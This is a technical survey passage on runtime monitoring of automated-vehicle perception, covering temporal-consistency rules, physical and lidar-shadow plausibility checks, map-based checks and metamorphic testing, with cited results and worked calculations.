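One rule requires that any object detected with confidence above 0.8, and not near the edge of the image, also appear in the previous frame with confidence above 0.7. The edge condition prevents alarms when objects enter the camera's view normally. But a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van can break the rule even if every detection is correct. The rule also checks only objects in the current frame, so it gives no alarm at the moment an object vanishes.

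Another rule is meant to require that an object's box overlap its previous box by at least 30%. As printed, the formula requires only that the previous frame contain some object *b* for which "if *b* is the same object, the boxes overlap" is true. Any different object satisfies this, because the "if" part is false. Replacing "if" with "and" would fix this. A formal language makes a rule's meaning exact, but engineers still have to check that it is the meaning they intended.

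In a driving simulator with about ten objects per frame, Balakrishnan and colleagues found that each rule took roughly half a millisecond to check. The time grows exponentially with the number of objects a rule compares at once. They measured only the computing time, not how many perception errors the rules catch.

Later logics extend what a rule can describe. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) combines TQTL with a more expressive spatial logic. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) replaces the object list with an embedding, a list of numbers that a network computes from each image. Its rules refer to the distance between the current image's embedding and those of chosen example images. The monitor therefore doesn't depend on the detector, but it does depend on the embedding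 network placing similar situations close together.

### Inconsistency as a sign of missed objects

In *Failing to Learn* (2017; journal version 2018), Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues ran an early test of how well inconsistency predicts errors. They used two cues to look for cars that a camera-based detector had missed.

The temporal cue uses a tracker to follow an image patch from an earlier detection into the current frame. The Hungarian algorithm then matches tracks with current detections that overlap them by at least 50%. Any track left unmatched becomes a candidate miss. Unlike the flicker rule, this cue can flag a gap as soon as it begins.

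The stereo cue uses two cameras mounted side by side. An object appears in a slightly different position in each image, and the shift is larger for nearby objects. A program estimates this shift for every pixel. It then moves each detection box from the right image into the left image, using the median shift inside the box. If no detection in the left image matches the moved box, the box is a candidate miss.

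Many candidates are not real misses. The tracker may have drifted or followed the same car twice, and the estimated shift is unreliable for small objects. A false detection that appears in only one frame or camera also leaves an unmatched box. The researchers therefore trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to filter the candidates. It uses 11 features, including the candidate's position, size, confidence and overlap with other boxes, plus the track length for the temporal cue.

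They trained the detectors, tracker and filter on images from a video game, then tested the system on KITTI, a public dataset of real street scenes. The table gives the average precision, which is 1 when every real miss ranks above every false candidate.

| Detector | Temporal, unfiltered | Temporal, filtered | Stereo, unfiltered | Stereo, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
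| Faster R-CNN | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| RRC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

RRC was the most accurate of the three detectors, and its inconsistencies were a good sign of missed cars even without the filter. But the score of 0.94 covers only the candidates. Missed cars that never became candidates don't affect it, so it doesn't mean that the system found 94% of all missed cars.

With RRC, the temporal cue flagged 1,335 errors and the stereo cue 1,509, but only 493 errors were flagged by both. Using both cues finds many more errors than using either alone. The small overlap also suggests that both cues missed many others. If the cues were independent and every flagged error were real, there would be about 1,335 × 1,509 / 493, or 4,100, errors in total, and both cues would have missed about 1,700 of them. False candidates make this estimate too high, while errors that both cues miss for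 the same reason make it too low.

Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't find an object that the detector misses in every frame from both cameras. The system is still useful for finding places where a detector is unstable. In recordings from Oxford, several intersections had about twice as many flagged errors per frame as others that looked similar.

### Predicting errors in individual frames

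*PTC-IoU* (Geng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses inconsistency to decide which frames a small computer beside a camera should send to a stronger detector elsewhere. The computer runs a fast detector and gives each frame a score between 0 and 1, the product of three factors.

The first part measures whether detections persist, weighted by confidence. Suppose the detector finds two cars in one frame, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and only the first car in the next frame, with a confidence of 0.7. The frames share 0.7, and their total, counting the shared part once, is 1.7 + 0.7 − 0.7 = 1.7. The score is 0.7/1.7, or about 0.41.

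The second part measures whether each box has one clear counterpart in the previous frame. The third detects jumps by assuming an object repeats its last movement and comparing the predicted box with the new one. The calculation takes 2.2 milliseconds per frame, compared with more than 10 for neural networks that estimate detection quality.

The researchers compared ways of choosing which 30% of the frames to send to the stronger detector. The table gives the average precision of the final detections in roadside, aerial and pedestrian videos.

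| Frames sent to the stronger detector | Roadside | Aerial | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.636 | 0.119 | 0.254 |
| 30%, chosen at random | 0.670 | 0.184 | 0.290 |
| 30%, chosen by temporal consistency | 0.680 | 0.214 | 0.313 |
| 30%, chosen by a trained predictor (XGBoost) | 0.682 | 0.231 | 0.326 |
| All | 0.748 | 0.336 | 0.380 |

Temporal consistency beat random choice in all three cases, so it carries information about errors. But on the roadside videos, most of the improvement came simply from sending 30% of the frames. Crowds can also lower the score, because two people standing close together have overlapping boxes even when both detections are correct.

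A high score is weak evidence that a frame is right, because persistent errors can also score highly, as Geng and colleagues note. Two successive frames with no detections get a perfect score of 1, whether the road is empty or the detector has missed everyone on it.

*TRIM* looks for signs of missed objects in the detector's internal activity instead of its output. It trains a monitor on labelled lidar data to recognise frames in which the detector misses at least one road user in a corridor ahead of the car. The monitor ranked a random frame with a miss above a random frame without one 68.6% of the time when it used single frames, and 70.4% when it used four frames covering 1.5 seconds. Guessing would give 50%. Averaging the detector's highest confidence score over four frames did worse than guessing, probably because busy scenes contain both more misses and more confident detections.

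If set to catch 95% of the frames with a miss, the four-frame monitor would also raise an alarm in 76% of the frames without one, compared with 82% for a single-frame monitor. About 15% of the test frames contained a miss, so an alarm at this setting would raise the probability of a miss only to about 18%, which is far too low to justify braking.

A version of the monitor predicted misses half a second ahead about as well as it recognised current ones. The researchers suggest that persistent errors may be part of the reason, since an object missed now may still be missed half a second later. Checks on the output tend to overlook such persistent errors.

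### Flicker hidden by the tracker

A tracker can remove flicker before a monitor receives the object list. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video on small computers, keeps an established object in its output for up to two consecutive detector frames without a match. A car that the detector finds only in every third frame could therefore appear to be present continuously. Keeping objects for five or eight frames reduced accuracy, because boxes stayed in the output after they no longer fitted the scene.

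Class changes can disappear in the same way. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), on traffic-sign recognition, evaluates classification on labels that the software has already stabilised over time, and calculates label consistency only for tracks of at least five frames. This is a sensible way to judge the labels the rest of the car will receive, but it doesn't show how unstable the classifier is.

Smoothing can also make it hard to tell where stability comes from. *WASABI* (2026) stabilises a car's description of the lanes around it, partly by tracking lanes and taking a majority vote over ten frames. Removing the tracking raised the flicker rate only from 2.71% to 2.78%, because a later correction step partly duplicated its effect. The tracking also has a drawback, since it withholds a new lane until the system has matched it in three consecutive frames.

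The planner still benefits from a stable list, and Uber's software would have predicted the pedestrian's movement better if it had kept her history. A monitor should therefore receive the detector's raw output as well as the smoothed list. Alternatively, the tracker can report how many frames ago the detector last found each object. A temporal diagnostic graph could include tests of both the raw output and the smoothed list.

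### Successive frames as evidence

Even raw detections from successive frames aren't independent evidence, because the frames show nearly the same scene. If a network misclassifies a poster of a person as a pedestrian, ten matching detections are hardly better evidence than one.

The same problem affects the error rates that developers measure. Suppose they label 10 clips of 300 frames each, and errors in any two frames of the same clip have a correlation of *ρ* = 0.5. The equivalent number of independent frames is

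3,000 / (1 + 299 × 0.5) ≈ 20

For a measured miss rate of 10%, the standard error would be about 0.5 percentage points with 3,000 independent frames, but about 7 points with 20. Recording at twice the frame rate would double the number of frames but add almost no information.

*Look Inside Each Video* (2026), on finding unusual events in video, recommends estimating uncertainty by resampling whole videos. Developers draw videos at random, allowing duplicates, and recalculate the result, repeating the process many times. The spread of the results shows how much they depend on which videos the developers happened to record. In the night-street test of Kang and colleagues, all the alarms came from a single camera, so the 96% precision gives little indication of how the flicker rule would perform on other streets.

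## Physical laws, maps and scene geometry as checks

A detector that reports a four-metre-tall pedestrian in every frame passes every check for flicker, even though no pedestrian is that tall. Physical limits can expose some of these persistent errors, and engineers can write most of the limits as short inequalities. Choosing the tolerances is harder, because they must be wide enough to allow for measurement error and for unusual events on real roads.

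### Speed and acceleration

Between two frames, an object can travel no further than the top speed of its class allows. If each reported position *p* may be wrong by up to *ε*, the reports must satisfy

|*p*(*t* + Δ*t*) − *p*(*t*)| ≤ *v*max Δ*t* + 2*ε*

The fastest sprinters reach about 12 metres per second. At ten frames a second and with an *ε* of 50 centimetres, a pedestrian's reported position can therefore change by up to 2.2 metres between frames. A bigger jump means a position or the class is wrong, or the two reports belong to different people. This limit has exceptions, since a person standing on the back of a lorry can travel at 20 metres per second.

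Tyres limit how hard a car can turn. A car at speed *v* on a curve of radius *r* accelerates sideways at *v*²/*r*, and ordinary tyres on a dry road allow roughly 10 m/s². A car reported at 20 m/s on a curve with a 25 m radius would need 16 m/s², so the reported speed or path must be wrong.

Acceleration is harder to check than speed because the monitor has to calculate it from at least three positions:

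*a* ≈ (*p*₁ − 2*p*₂ + *p*₃) / Δ*t*²

If each position is wrong by 10 centimetres, the errors can add up to 40 centimetres in the numerator. With positions a tenth of a second apart, this creates a false acceleration of up to 40 m/s², four times the tyres' limit. With positions one second apart, it creates at most 0.4 m/s², but the monitor then needs two seconds of data before it can raise an alarm.

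### Size and contact with the ground

A camera image fixes an object's real height once the distance is known. If the object is *h* pixels tall in the image, *Z* metres away, and the camera's focal length is *f* pixels, its height is

*H* = *hZ* / *f*

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person who is 85 pixels tall in the image and 20 metres away is 1.7 metres tall. If the detector placed the same person at 40 metres, the calculated height would be 3.4 metres, which is impossible.

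The check misses smaller errors because people differ in height. If the monitor accepts anyone between 0.8 and 2.2 metres tall, it accepts any distance from about 9 to 26 metres for those 85 pixels. The check can also be circular. A single camera doesn't measure distance directly, so a network may estimate it from a normal human height. The height calculated from that distance is then normal even if the distance is wrong, so the test needs a separate distance measurement, such as one from lidar.

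The point where an object touches the ground gives another estimate of its distance. On a flat road, that point appears *fc*/*Z* pixels below the horizon, where *c* is the camera's height. For a camera 1.5 metres above the road, this is 75 pixels at 20 metres. But if the car's nose dips by one degree under braking, the image shifts by about 17 pixels. A monitor that ignored the dip could calculate 16 or 26 metres, depending on the direction of the shift, and flag a correct detection as wrong.

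### Solid objects and their shadows

Two solid objects cannot occupy the same place. For two cars in the same lane with lengths *L*₁ and *L*₂, the centres must be at least (*L*₁ + *L*₂)/2 apart, or 4.5 metres if both cars are 4.5 metres long. If each position may be wrong by up to 50 centimetres, the monitor can flag an error only when the reported distance between centres is below 3.5 metres. It also has to allow for boxes that overlap when the objects don't, as when a person leans in through a car window.

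*WorldLens* (2025) lists similar rules for judging AI-generated driving videos. Human annotators check that objects don't float or pass through one another, and that shadows and glare change smoothly. The smoothness rule is much harder to write as an inequality than the others.

A solid object also stops the laser beams that hit it, so a lidar records nothing in the region behind it. If the lidar is at height *H* and the far side of an object of height *h* is *d* metres away, the length of this shadow on the ground is

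*l* = *dh* / (*H* − *h*)

A child 1.2 metres tall, standing 10 metres from a lidar mounted 1.8 metres above the road, casts a shadow 20 metres long. The shadow of anything at least 1.8 metres tall extends to the end of the lidar's range.

Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020) manually inspected 607 labelled objects in street scans for *Shadow-Catcher* and found a recognisable shadow behind 597. Their program looks for laser returns inside the shadow that a reported object should cast. It considers only the lowest 20 centimetres above the ground, to exclude branches and signs. It gives more weight to returns near the middle of the shadow than to those at its edges, because a slightly misplaced box could explain returns at the edges.

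The researchers tested the program on phantoms they had added 5 to 8 metres in front of the car. It flagged 94% of the phantoms, but also 6.9% of the real objects, because larger objects behind them had produced returns inside the expected shadow. With 20 real objects in view, this rate means more than one false alarm per frame on average.

The test weakens with distance. In the same dataset, a patch of road 2 metres square contains an average of 859 returns at 5 to 10 metres but only 10 at 45 to 50 metres, so a small empty area that far away may be a shadow or just a gap between beams. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2022) describes the reverse test, which looks for shadows that no reported object explains. These shadows may belong to missed objects.

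Lidar also cannot rule out objects in shadows, where its beams don't reach. Hu, Ziglar and colleagues (2019), in *What You See is What You Get*, divide the space around the car into small cells. A cell is free if a beam crossed it, occupied if it contains a return, and otherwise unknown. A car reported in free cells fails the free-space check described earlier, but one reported in unknown cells may be real.

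According to *SSC-Priors* (2026), lidar software commonly treats a scan as an unordered set of points, which discards information about the space the beams crossed. A monitor that uses this information therefore has evidence that a detector working only from the points ignores. Hu and colleagues instead gave the cells to the detector as an extra input, which made it more accurate but leaves a monitor less independent evidence.

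### Evidence against an object and lack of evidence

A monitor should distinguish a report that contradicts the evidence from one that it has no means of testing. Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch (2020), in *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems*, do this for a network of roadside sensors. Let *T* express how well placed a sensor is to judge an object, given its general reliability, its field of view and anything blocking the view. Let *A* express how plausible the object's own attributes are. The method then divides belief into three parts:

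| Possibility | Share of belief |
|---|---|
| The object exists | *TA* |
| The object does not exist | *T*(1 − *A*) |
| Unknown | 1 − *T* |

Suppose a sensor with a clear view (*T* = 0.9) reports an object of very unlikely size (*A* = 0.2). The method assigns 18% to the object existing, 72% to it not existing and 10% to unknown. If the sensor reports a plausible object (*A* = 1) where its view is mostly blocked (*T* = 0.1), the corresponding shares are 10%, 0% and 90%. A single probability of existence could be low in both cases, but only the first gives a reason to delete the object.

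Geissler and colleagues also collect these results over time. Individual implausible objects may be chance errors, but a steady pattern from one sensor suggests a systematic fault. For example, the air blast from passing vehicles may have turned the sensor on its mounting.

### Fitting a model car to a reported car

Vivekanandan, Maier and Zöllner (2022), in *Plausibility Verification For 3D Object Detectors Using Energy-Based Optimization*, combine several constraints into one score for each car that a camera network reports. They call the score an energy. It is zero for a perfect fit and rises with every mismatch. It is a weighted sum of four terms:

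- **Height above the ground:** (*z* − *h*/2 − *g*)², where *z* is the height of the box's centre, *h* the height of the box and *g* the height of the road below it.
- **Tilt:** (1 − cos *θ*)², where *θ* is the angle between the box's vertical axis and a line perpendicular to the road.
- **Shape:** the average squared distance between the lidar points in the box and the surface of a model car, with a reduced penalty for outlying points.
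- **Silhouette:** the mismatch between the model's outline and the outline that a second network finds in the camera image.

The program first discards boxes with implausible dimensions, too few lidar points or no matching outline, along with those that float or tilt too much. For each remaining box, it adjusts the model's position, orientation and shape to minimize the energy. A truck that the network has mistaken for a car may still fit fairly well, so a further adjustment presses the model's wheels onto the road, which hardly changes the fit for a real car but should worsen it for a truck.

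The program rejects a car if the energy is above 0.5, a threshold the researchers chose using artificially shifted boxes. This threshold allows a car to float up to 71 centimetres above the road if only the height term is applied, or to lean up to 73 degrees if only the tilt term is applied. These two terms can therefore catch gross errors but can't confirm a position to within 50 centimetres.

On the easy category of the KITTI street dataset, the filter removed many phantoms and raised average precision well above the camera network's. It also rejected some real cars whose lidar points were distorted by motion or sensor noise. Checking each detection took an average of 0.68 seconds on an ordinary processor, so ten cars would take almost 7 seconds unless the program checked them in parallel.

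### Predicting what the radar should receive

A similar idea works for radar, where a reported vehicle should produce a particular pattern of reflections. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier, 2026) checks a vehicle's predicted heading against that pattern. A heading error of 5 degrees makes a car moving at 20 metres per second seem to drift sideways at 1.7 metres per second, so a near miss can be predicted as a collision.

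A neural network first estimates the vehicle's position, size and heading from a single radar measurement. A physical model then calculates which sides of the vehicle are visible to the radar, how strongly each part should reflect, and how many detections each part should produce. Wheels produce extra detections because different parts of a rolling wheel move at different speeds, from zero to twice the speed of the car.

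The program compares the predicted and observed patterns along each side using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far detections would have to move, on average, to turn one pattern into the other. For example, if the model predicts that all detections will be 1 metre from a corner, but half are there and half are 2 metres away, half would have to move 1 metre, so the distance is 0.5 metres. The program calculates this distance for the location, number and intensity of the detections. It repeats this for 21 headings, from 10 degrees left of the network's estimate to 10 degrees right, and chooses the heading with the lowest total.

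On 1,192 test frames, the correction reduced the root-mean-square heading error from 5.28 to 4.29 degrees. The share of frames with an error of at least 5 degrees fell from 23.7% to 15.9%. But the physical model has errors of its own. Even when given the true heading, which needs no correction, it made corrections with a root-mean-square size of 4.34 degrees. The physical model can help with large errors, but a disagreement of 3 or 4 degrees between it and the network is little evidence that the network is wrong.

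Scores also can't be compared between frames, because the program rescales the distances within each frame so that the best heading gets 0 and the worst gets 1. At least one heading therefore always scores 0, even if the reflections come from a wall rather than a vehicle. To detect phantoms, engineers would need to keep the original distances and find a threshold for them. They would also need more varied data, since all the recordings show one test car in an indoor hall, within 25 metres of a stationary radar.

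### Maps as a source of expectations

Many automated vehicles carry a high-definition map, which records lanes, crossings and other fixed features to within centimetres. The map supports several checks:

- **Drivable area:** a car reported in the middle of a building is in the wrong place or doesn't exist.
- **Lane direction:** a car that appears to face against the traffic may have a heading error of 180 degrees, though it could also be a wrong-way driver.
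- **Expected signs:** if the map has a stop sign 30 metres ahead, the view is clear and the detector reports no sign, it has probably missed one.
- **Static structure:** lidar returns that coincide with a mapped wall are probably the wall, while returns well in front of it come from something else.

The test for expected signs is unusual because it can reveal a missed object without a second detector, but it works only for objects on the map.

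All these checks depend on knowing where the automated car is. A car 1.8 metres wide in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane has 85 centimetres to spare on each side. If the automated car's estimate of its own position is wrong by 1 metre sideways, every correctly detected car in the centre of its lane will seem partly in the next one. An error of one degree in the automated car's heading has the same effect on objects 60 metres away. In both cases, many objects fail the check at once and appear shifted in the same direction, which suggests a localisation error rather than many separate detection errors.

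An outdated map also causes false alarms, but these recur at the same place for every vehicle that passes. After a city moves a lane, correctly detected cars in the new lane conflict with the old map until someone updates it.

### Detecting changes to the map

Lambert and Hays (2021), in *Trust, but Verify*, measured how often such changes occur in six North American cities. They divided the streets into squares 30 metres wide and counted permanent changes to lanes and pedestrian crossings. Over five months, about 7 in 1,000 squares changed in Pittsburgh and fewer than 1 in 1,000 in Palo Alto. A 10-kilometre route crosses about 330 squares, so at the Pittsburgh rate about two of them would change in five months.

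To detect changes, the researchers draw the map as it should look from the car's camera and give the drawing and the real image to a neural network, which classifies them as matching or not. Real changes are too rare to train on, so the researchers create false maps by altering correct ones, for example by deleting a crossing or adding a cycle lane.

On artificial changes, one of the best versions was about 84% accurate, averaged over changed and unchanged places. On real changes that were visible to the camera, its accuracy fell to 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. It recognised 67% of the changed views and wrongly flagged 22% of the unchanged ones. Lambert and Hays estimate that about one in 18,000 squares a vehicle encounters has changed. At that rate, with one decision per square, the network would raise roughly 6,000 false alarms for each correct alarm. They conclude that the network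 is not yet accurate enough for use on a vehicle.

Combining decisions from many drives could remove some of these false alarms, although worn paint might mislead the network on every drive. The method also relies on knowing the car's exact position, so a localisation error can look like a map change. *RTMap* (2025) therefore handles localisation and change detection together, using observations from repeated drives. *SceneEdited* (2025), a benchmark for updating 3D city maps from current images, also allows methods that correct the map without first marking what has changed.

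Lambert and Hays leave out temporary changes such as roadworks and expect the car's object detectors to handle them. This leaves a gap for a map-based monitor, because detectors may also struggle with roadworks, as the Waymo recall over construction zones showed.

### Detectors that already use the map

A map can check a detector independently only if the detector hasn't used it, and recent detectors increasingly use maps. *Scene Reconstruction as Mapping Priors for 3D Detection* (Fu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a Waymo detector that receives a detailed 3D reconstruction of the static surroundings along with camera and lidar data. Points that match the reconstruction are probably background, so the remaining points stand out as possible road users. Adding the reconstruction raised the detector's overall score, which combines detection and heading accuracy, from 80.1 to 81.7.

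If the map wrongly shows a solid structure where a van is parked, a detector that uses the map may dismiss the van's lidar points as background. A monitor that compares the result with the same map will find no contradiction. The detector's mistakes can also end up in the map. When no labels are available, Fu and colleagues first run the detector without a map and use its output to remove road users from one type of reconstruction. If the detector misses a parked car in that run, the car could remain in the map as background.

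In *Leveraging Vision-Based Point Cloud Map Priors for Camera-Based 3D Object Detection*, Käppeler, Mohan and Valada (2026) give a camera-based detector a map built from earlier camera drives. Its detection score rose from 0.287 to 0.299. The system needs to know the car's position on the map, and they leave robustness to outdated maps for later work.

Engineers can recover some independence by withholding part of the map, such as the lane directions, from the detector and using that part only for checks. Fu and colleagues' detector also works without a map, so a monitor could compare its outputs with and without one. A large difference would show that the map had influenced the result, but not whether it had helped. Running the detector twice would also take longer, as it needs 245 milliseconds without the map and 452 with it.

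### Real scenes that look wrong

Some real scenes break the rules, and some false ones satisfy them.

| Scene | Physical limits | Usual expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Person walking on a motorway | satisfied | violated, because pedestrians are not allowed there |
| Truck lying on its side across the road | satisfied | violated, because trucks stand upright and follow lanes |
| Person four metres tall on a billboard | violated by height and lack of ground contact | violated |
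| Life-size poster of a person at a bus stop | satisfied within normal tolerances | satisfied |
| Person reflected in a shop window | violated, because the person appears behind a solid wall | violated |

The overturned truck shows how easily an expectation can be mistaken for a physical law. In the energy method by Vivekanandan and colleagues, a vehicle tilted 90 degrees has a tilt term of 1, twice the threshold, so the method would reject a real car lying on its side. Many detectors avoid this problem because they report only a heading and draw every box upright. Their boxes pass the tilt test whether or not the vehicle is upright.

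The billboard and the reflection have ordinary causes, and a monitor is right to reject them as pedestrians. But it shouldn't simply delete a reflected person, because the real one may be standing beside the car. The poster is the hardest case in the table. A flatness check could help, since the lidar points on a poster lie in a plane, unlike those on a person.

Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, discuss a case in which the detections were arguably correct. A Tesla was following a truck that carried traffic lights, and the Tesla's display showed a stream of lights passing through the car. The lights were real, but the car treated them as fixed to the road, which made them appear to violate the rule that two solids can't occupy the same place. A failed physical check would have revealed an error in the car's description of the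 scene, but blaming the detector would have been a mistake.

In simulations by Elhafsi and colleagues, traffic lights carried on a truck and pictures of stop signs made a car stop in unsafe places, such as the middle of an intersection. Their monitor converts the scene into a written description and asks a language model whether anything in it could mislead the car. The language model can use knowledge that is hard to write as an inequality, such as the fact that traffic lights on a truck are cargo.

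GPT-4o, a model from 2024, can also make wrong judgements. In one example from *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025), it classified a billboard with a stop sign as normal on the grounds that the sign was a useful safety reminder. In another, it flagged a truck carrying a traffic light, but only because the truck seemed badly aligned.

### What a violation proves

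When a report breaks a true physical limit by more than the tolerance, there must be an error, which may be in the object's reported position, size, speed or class, or in something the test relied on, such as the camera's calibration. A report that violates a learned prior, which is a pattern found in earlier data, is unusual but not necessarily wrong.

*Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) describes Fixy, a system that learns how quantities such as box volume and speed are distributed in labelled data and then ranks unusual cases for people to inspect. This use suits learned priors because an odd but correct case takes only a little of an inspector's time.

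In a moving car, the same prior could cause frequent false alarms. Suppose a monitor flags every box whose volume falls outside the range that covers 99.9% of real objects. With 20 objects at ten frames a second, it checks 200 boxes a second and flags a correct one every five seconds on average. A bus of unusual length could trigger the alarm in every frame while it is in view.

A learned prior can still be useful if the monitor weighs it against the other evidence. Suppose a pedestrian is present at a given spot on a motorway in only 1 of 10,000 cases, and each detection multiplies the odds by 20, as in the earlier tracking example. If successive detections were independent, the probability would be about 0.2% after one detection, 4% after two and 44% after three. Two detections would pass the 1% threshold for braking derived earlier. A rule that pedestrians never appear on motorways amounts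 to a prior of zero, and no number of detections could raise it.

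## One network tested on transformed inputs and several viewpoints

Physical limits and maps bring outside knowledge to a check. Engineers can also test a network against its own answers, by giving it an altered copy of an image for which they know how the answer should change. If *x* is the image, *T* the alteration and *f* the network, the outputs should satisfy

*f*(*Tx*) = *T*′*f*(*x*)

where *T*′ is the change that *T* should cause in the answer. Mirroring a street scene, for example, should mirror every box but leave the distances and most classes unchanged.

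Suppose a car lies between 200 and 300 pixels from the left edge of an image 1,000 pixels wide. In the mirrored copy, it lies between 700 and 800. If the network draws every box 10 pixels too far to the right, it reports 210 to 310 in the original and 710 to 810 in the copy. Mirrored back, the second box runs from 190 to 290. If both boxes match the car vertically, they share 80 of the 120 pixels of width they cover, so their IoU is 0.67 and their disagreement is 0.33. Each box has an IoU of 0.82 with the real car, so the disagreement is larger than either box's error of 0.18.

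Suppose the network makes every box 20 pixels too wide on each side. It reports 180 to 320 in the original and 680 to 820 in the copy. The second box matches the first when mirrored back, so the disagreement is zero, although each box has an IoU of only 0.71 with the car. Mirroring exposes sideways errors that have the same direction in both images, but not errors that are mirrored along with the object.

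### Metamorphic relations

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing and use it for programs whose correct output is hard to determine. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) gives the example of a program that looks for lesions in a medical image. The test relies on a rule, called a metamorphic relation, that the program should still find everything it found before when a tester extends the image to show more tissue.

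| Change to the image | Expected change in the detections | Where the relation can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | boxes are mirrored | arrows, text and traffic rules that differ between left and right |
| Shift by a few pixels | boxes shift by the same amount | objects at the edge of the image |
| Cropping | coordinates change by the width of the removed margin | objects cut by the new edge |
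| Slight change in brightness | none | details that become too dark or too bright to see |

Cropping needs particular care if the network also estimates distance. Enlarging the cropped image to the size of the original makes every object look closer, so the estimated distances should be shorter unless the network receives the new focal length.

The comparison needs a tolerance. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025), which tests perception shared between vehicles, states that requiring identical results causes many false positives because detections drift slightly. But a common tolerance, an IoU of at least 0.5, allows a box to shift sideways by a third of its width, or 1.5 metres for a car 4.5 metres long seen from the side.

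Researchers first used these relations to test driving software before deployment. *DeepTest* (2017) altered camera images and ran them through networks that calculate a steering angle. Where the outputs violated the relation, the mean squared error was 0.41 on the altered images and 0.035 on the originals, so the violations indicated real errors, mostly on the altered images. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) inserted extra objects into photographs and checked that the detector still reported the objects already there.

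### Checking the relations while driving

*MarMot* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) applied metamorphic relations during operation. A small rover follows a track marked with coloured tape, using a network that turns each camera image into a steering command. The monitor alters the image and runs the network again. If the image is mirrored, the steering angle *s* should change sign, so the score is |*s* + *s*′|, where *s*′ is the angle for the mirrored copy. The monitor combines the scores from the last ten images and raises an alarm if the result is more than 10% above the highest value from seven normal laps.

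The researchers tried five relations: mirroring, lower brightness, higher contrast, added noise and blur. Mirroring detected the most failures on the rover. The table covers two circuits and gives the share of recordings with an alarm, counting only those that ended with the rover leaving the track. It also includes results for a monitor that compares ten separately trained networks.

| Cause of the failure | Mirroring | Ten networks |
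|---|---|---|
| Image filters such as fog, noise or blur | 35% and 65% | 31% and 37% |
| Physical changes such as an obstacle or a flashlight | 44% and 56% | 11% and 11% |
| A badly trained network | 100% and 100% | 53% and 33% |

Mirroring caused false alarms on three normal laps of the second circuit and none of the first. The perfect score for badly trained networks is partly due to how the researchers made them, using unsuitable learning rates, noisy training images or random steering labels. These defects tend to make a network erratic. A network that had learned a consistent mistake, such as following the wrong kind of line, could steer wrongly in both the original and mirrored images and still pass.

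The advantage also didn't fully hold in a driving simulator, where mirroring detected 54% of the failures caused by weather and darkness. A monitor that flags unfamiliar images detected all of them, with a similar rate of false alarms.

### How closely disagreement follows error

In an early study, *Mirror, mirror on the wall, tell me, is the error small?*, Yang and Patras (2015) tested programs that locate body joints or facial features by running them on photographs and their mirror images. They mirrored the second result back, swapped its left and right labels, and measured the average distance between matching points. This distance, called the mirror error, correlated with the true error at about 0.6 to 0.7 for bodies and 0.64 to 0.74 for faces.

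With a correlation of 0.7, a straight-line prediction from the mirror error accounts for about half the variation in the true error. This is enough to choose difficult photographs for labelling, but not to bound the error in any single photograph. Some photographs had a large mirror error only because the program failed on the mirrored copy.

*Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests object detectors on nine copies of each image, with small changes in brightness, contrast, colour, noise and sharpness. It matches the detected boxes between every pair of copies and averages the IoU of the matched boxes to get a score. It then uses the score to judge which of two detectors did better on each of 1,000 street images from KITTI.

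The researchers used the F1 score as their reference, which combines precision and recall and requires labels. They set aside 870 images where either measure showed too small a difference between the detectors. On the other 130, the two measures agreed 95% of the time. The detectors' average confidence agreed with F1 only 55% of the time. But when the researchers compared a briefly trained detector with a fully trained one of the same type, their measure's agreement with F1 fell to 73% on 217 images. Ferreira and colleagues think monitors should be judged on how well they catch individual wrong predictions, which is also harder than ranking two detectors.

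The score averages only matched boxes, so it may not fall when the network misses an object. If the network detects a car and a pedestrian in one copy but only the car in another, and the two car boxes match perfectly, the pair scores 1. A pair with no detections scores 0, even if the road is empty.

Manoharan and colleagues explain the link between agreement and accuracy with a simplified model. If a detector finds an object in each copy independently with probability *p*, two copies give the same outcome with probability

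*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Two copies agree 82% of the time both when *p* = 0.9 and when *p* = 0.1, because at 0.1 both usually miss the object. More agreement therefore indicates better detection only if the detector is right more than half the time, which it isn't for objects it can't recognise.

### Comparison with the network's own confidence

The extra computing is worthwhile only if disagreement adds information to the confidence score, which the network produces anyway. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tested this for image classification with six mild changes, including a 2-degree rotation, blur and noise. In their main experiment, the network's confidence ranked a random correct prediction above a random wrong one 87.6% of the time. The consistency score did so only 81.9% of the time and took 8 to 15 times as much computing.

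The reason lies in how a classifier chooses a label. It calculates a score for each class and reports the class with the highest one. Let *γ* be the gap between the two highest scores and *Δ* the list of changes in all the scores when someone alters the image. The label can change only if

*γ* ≤ √2 ‖*Δ*‖

On unaltered test images with the same gap, correct and wrong predictions moved by nearly the same amount. Whether a label changed therefore depended mainly on the gap, which the original output already contains.

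Consistency did help when noise had made the network overconfident. Across four kinds of noise, checking whether the label stayed the same after blurring ranked predictions correctly 87.8% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the gap. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a label that changes may have come from the noise. But adding consistency to a combined score barely helped when the researchers trained the score on other types of corruption and tested it on noise.

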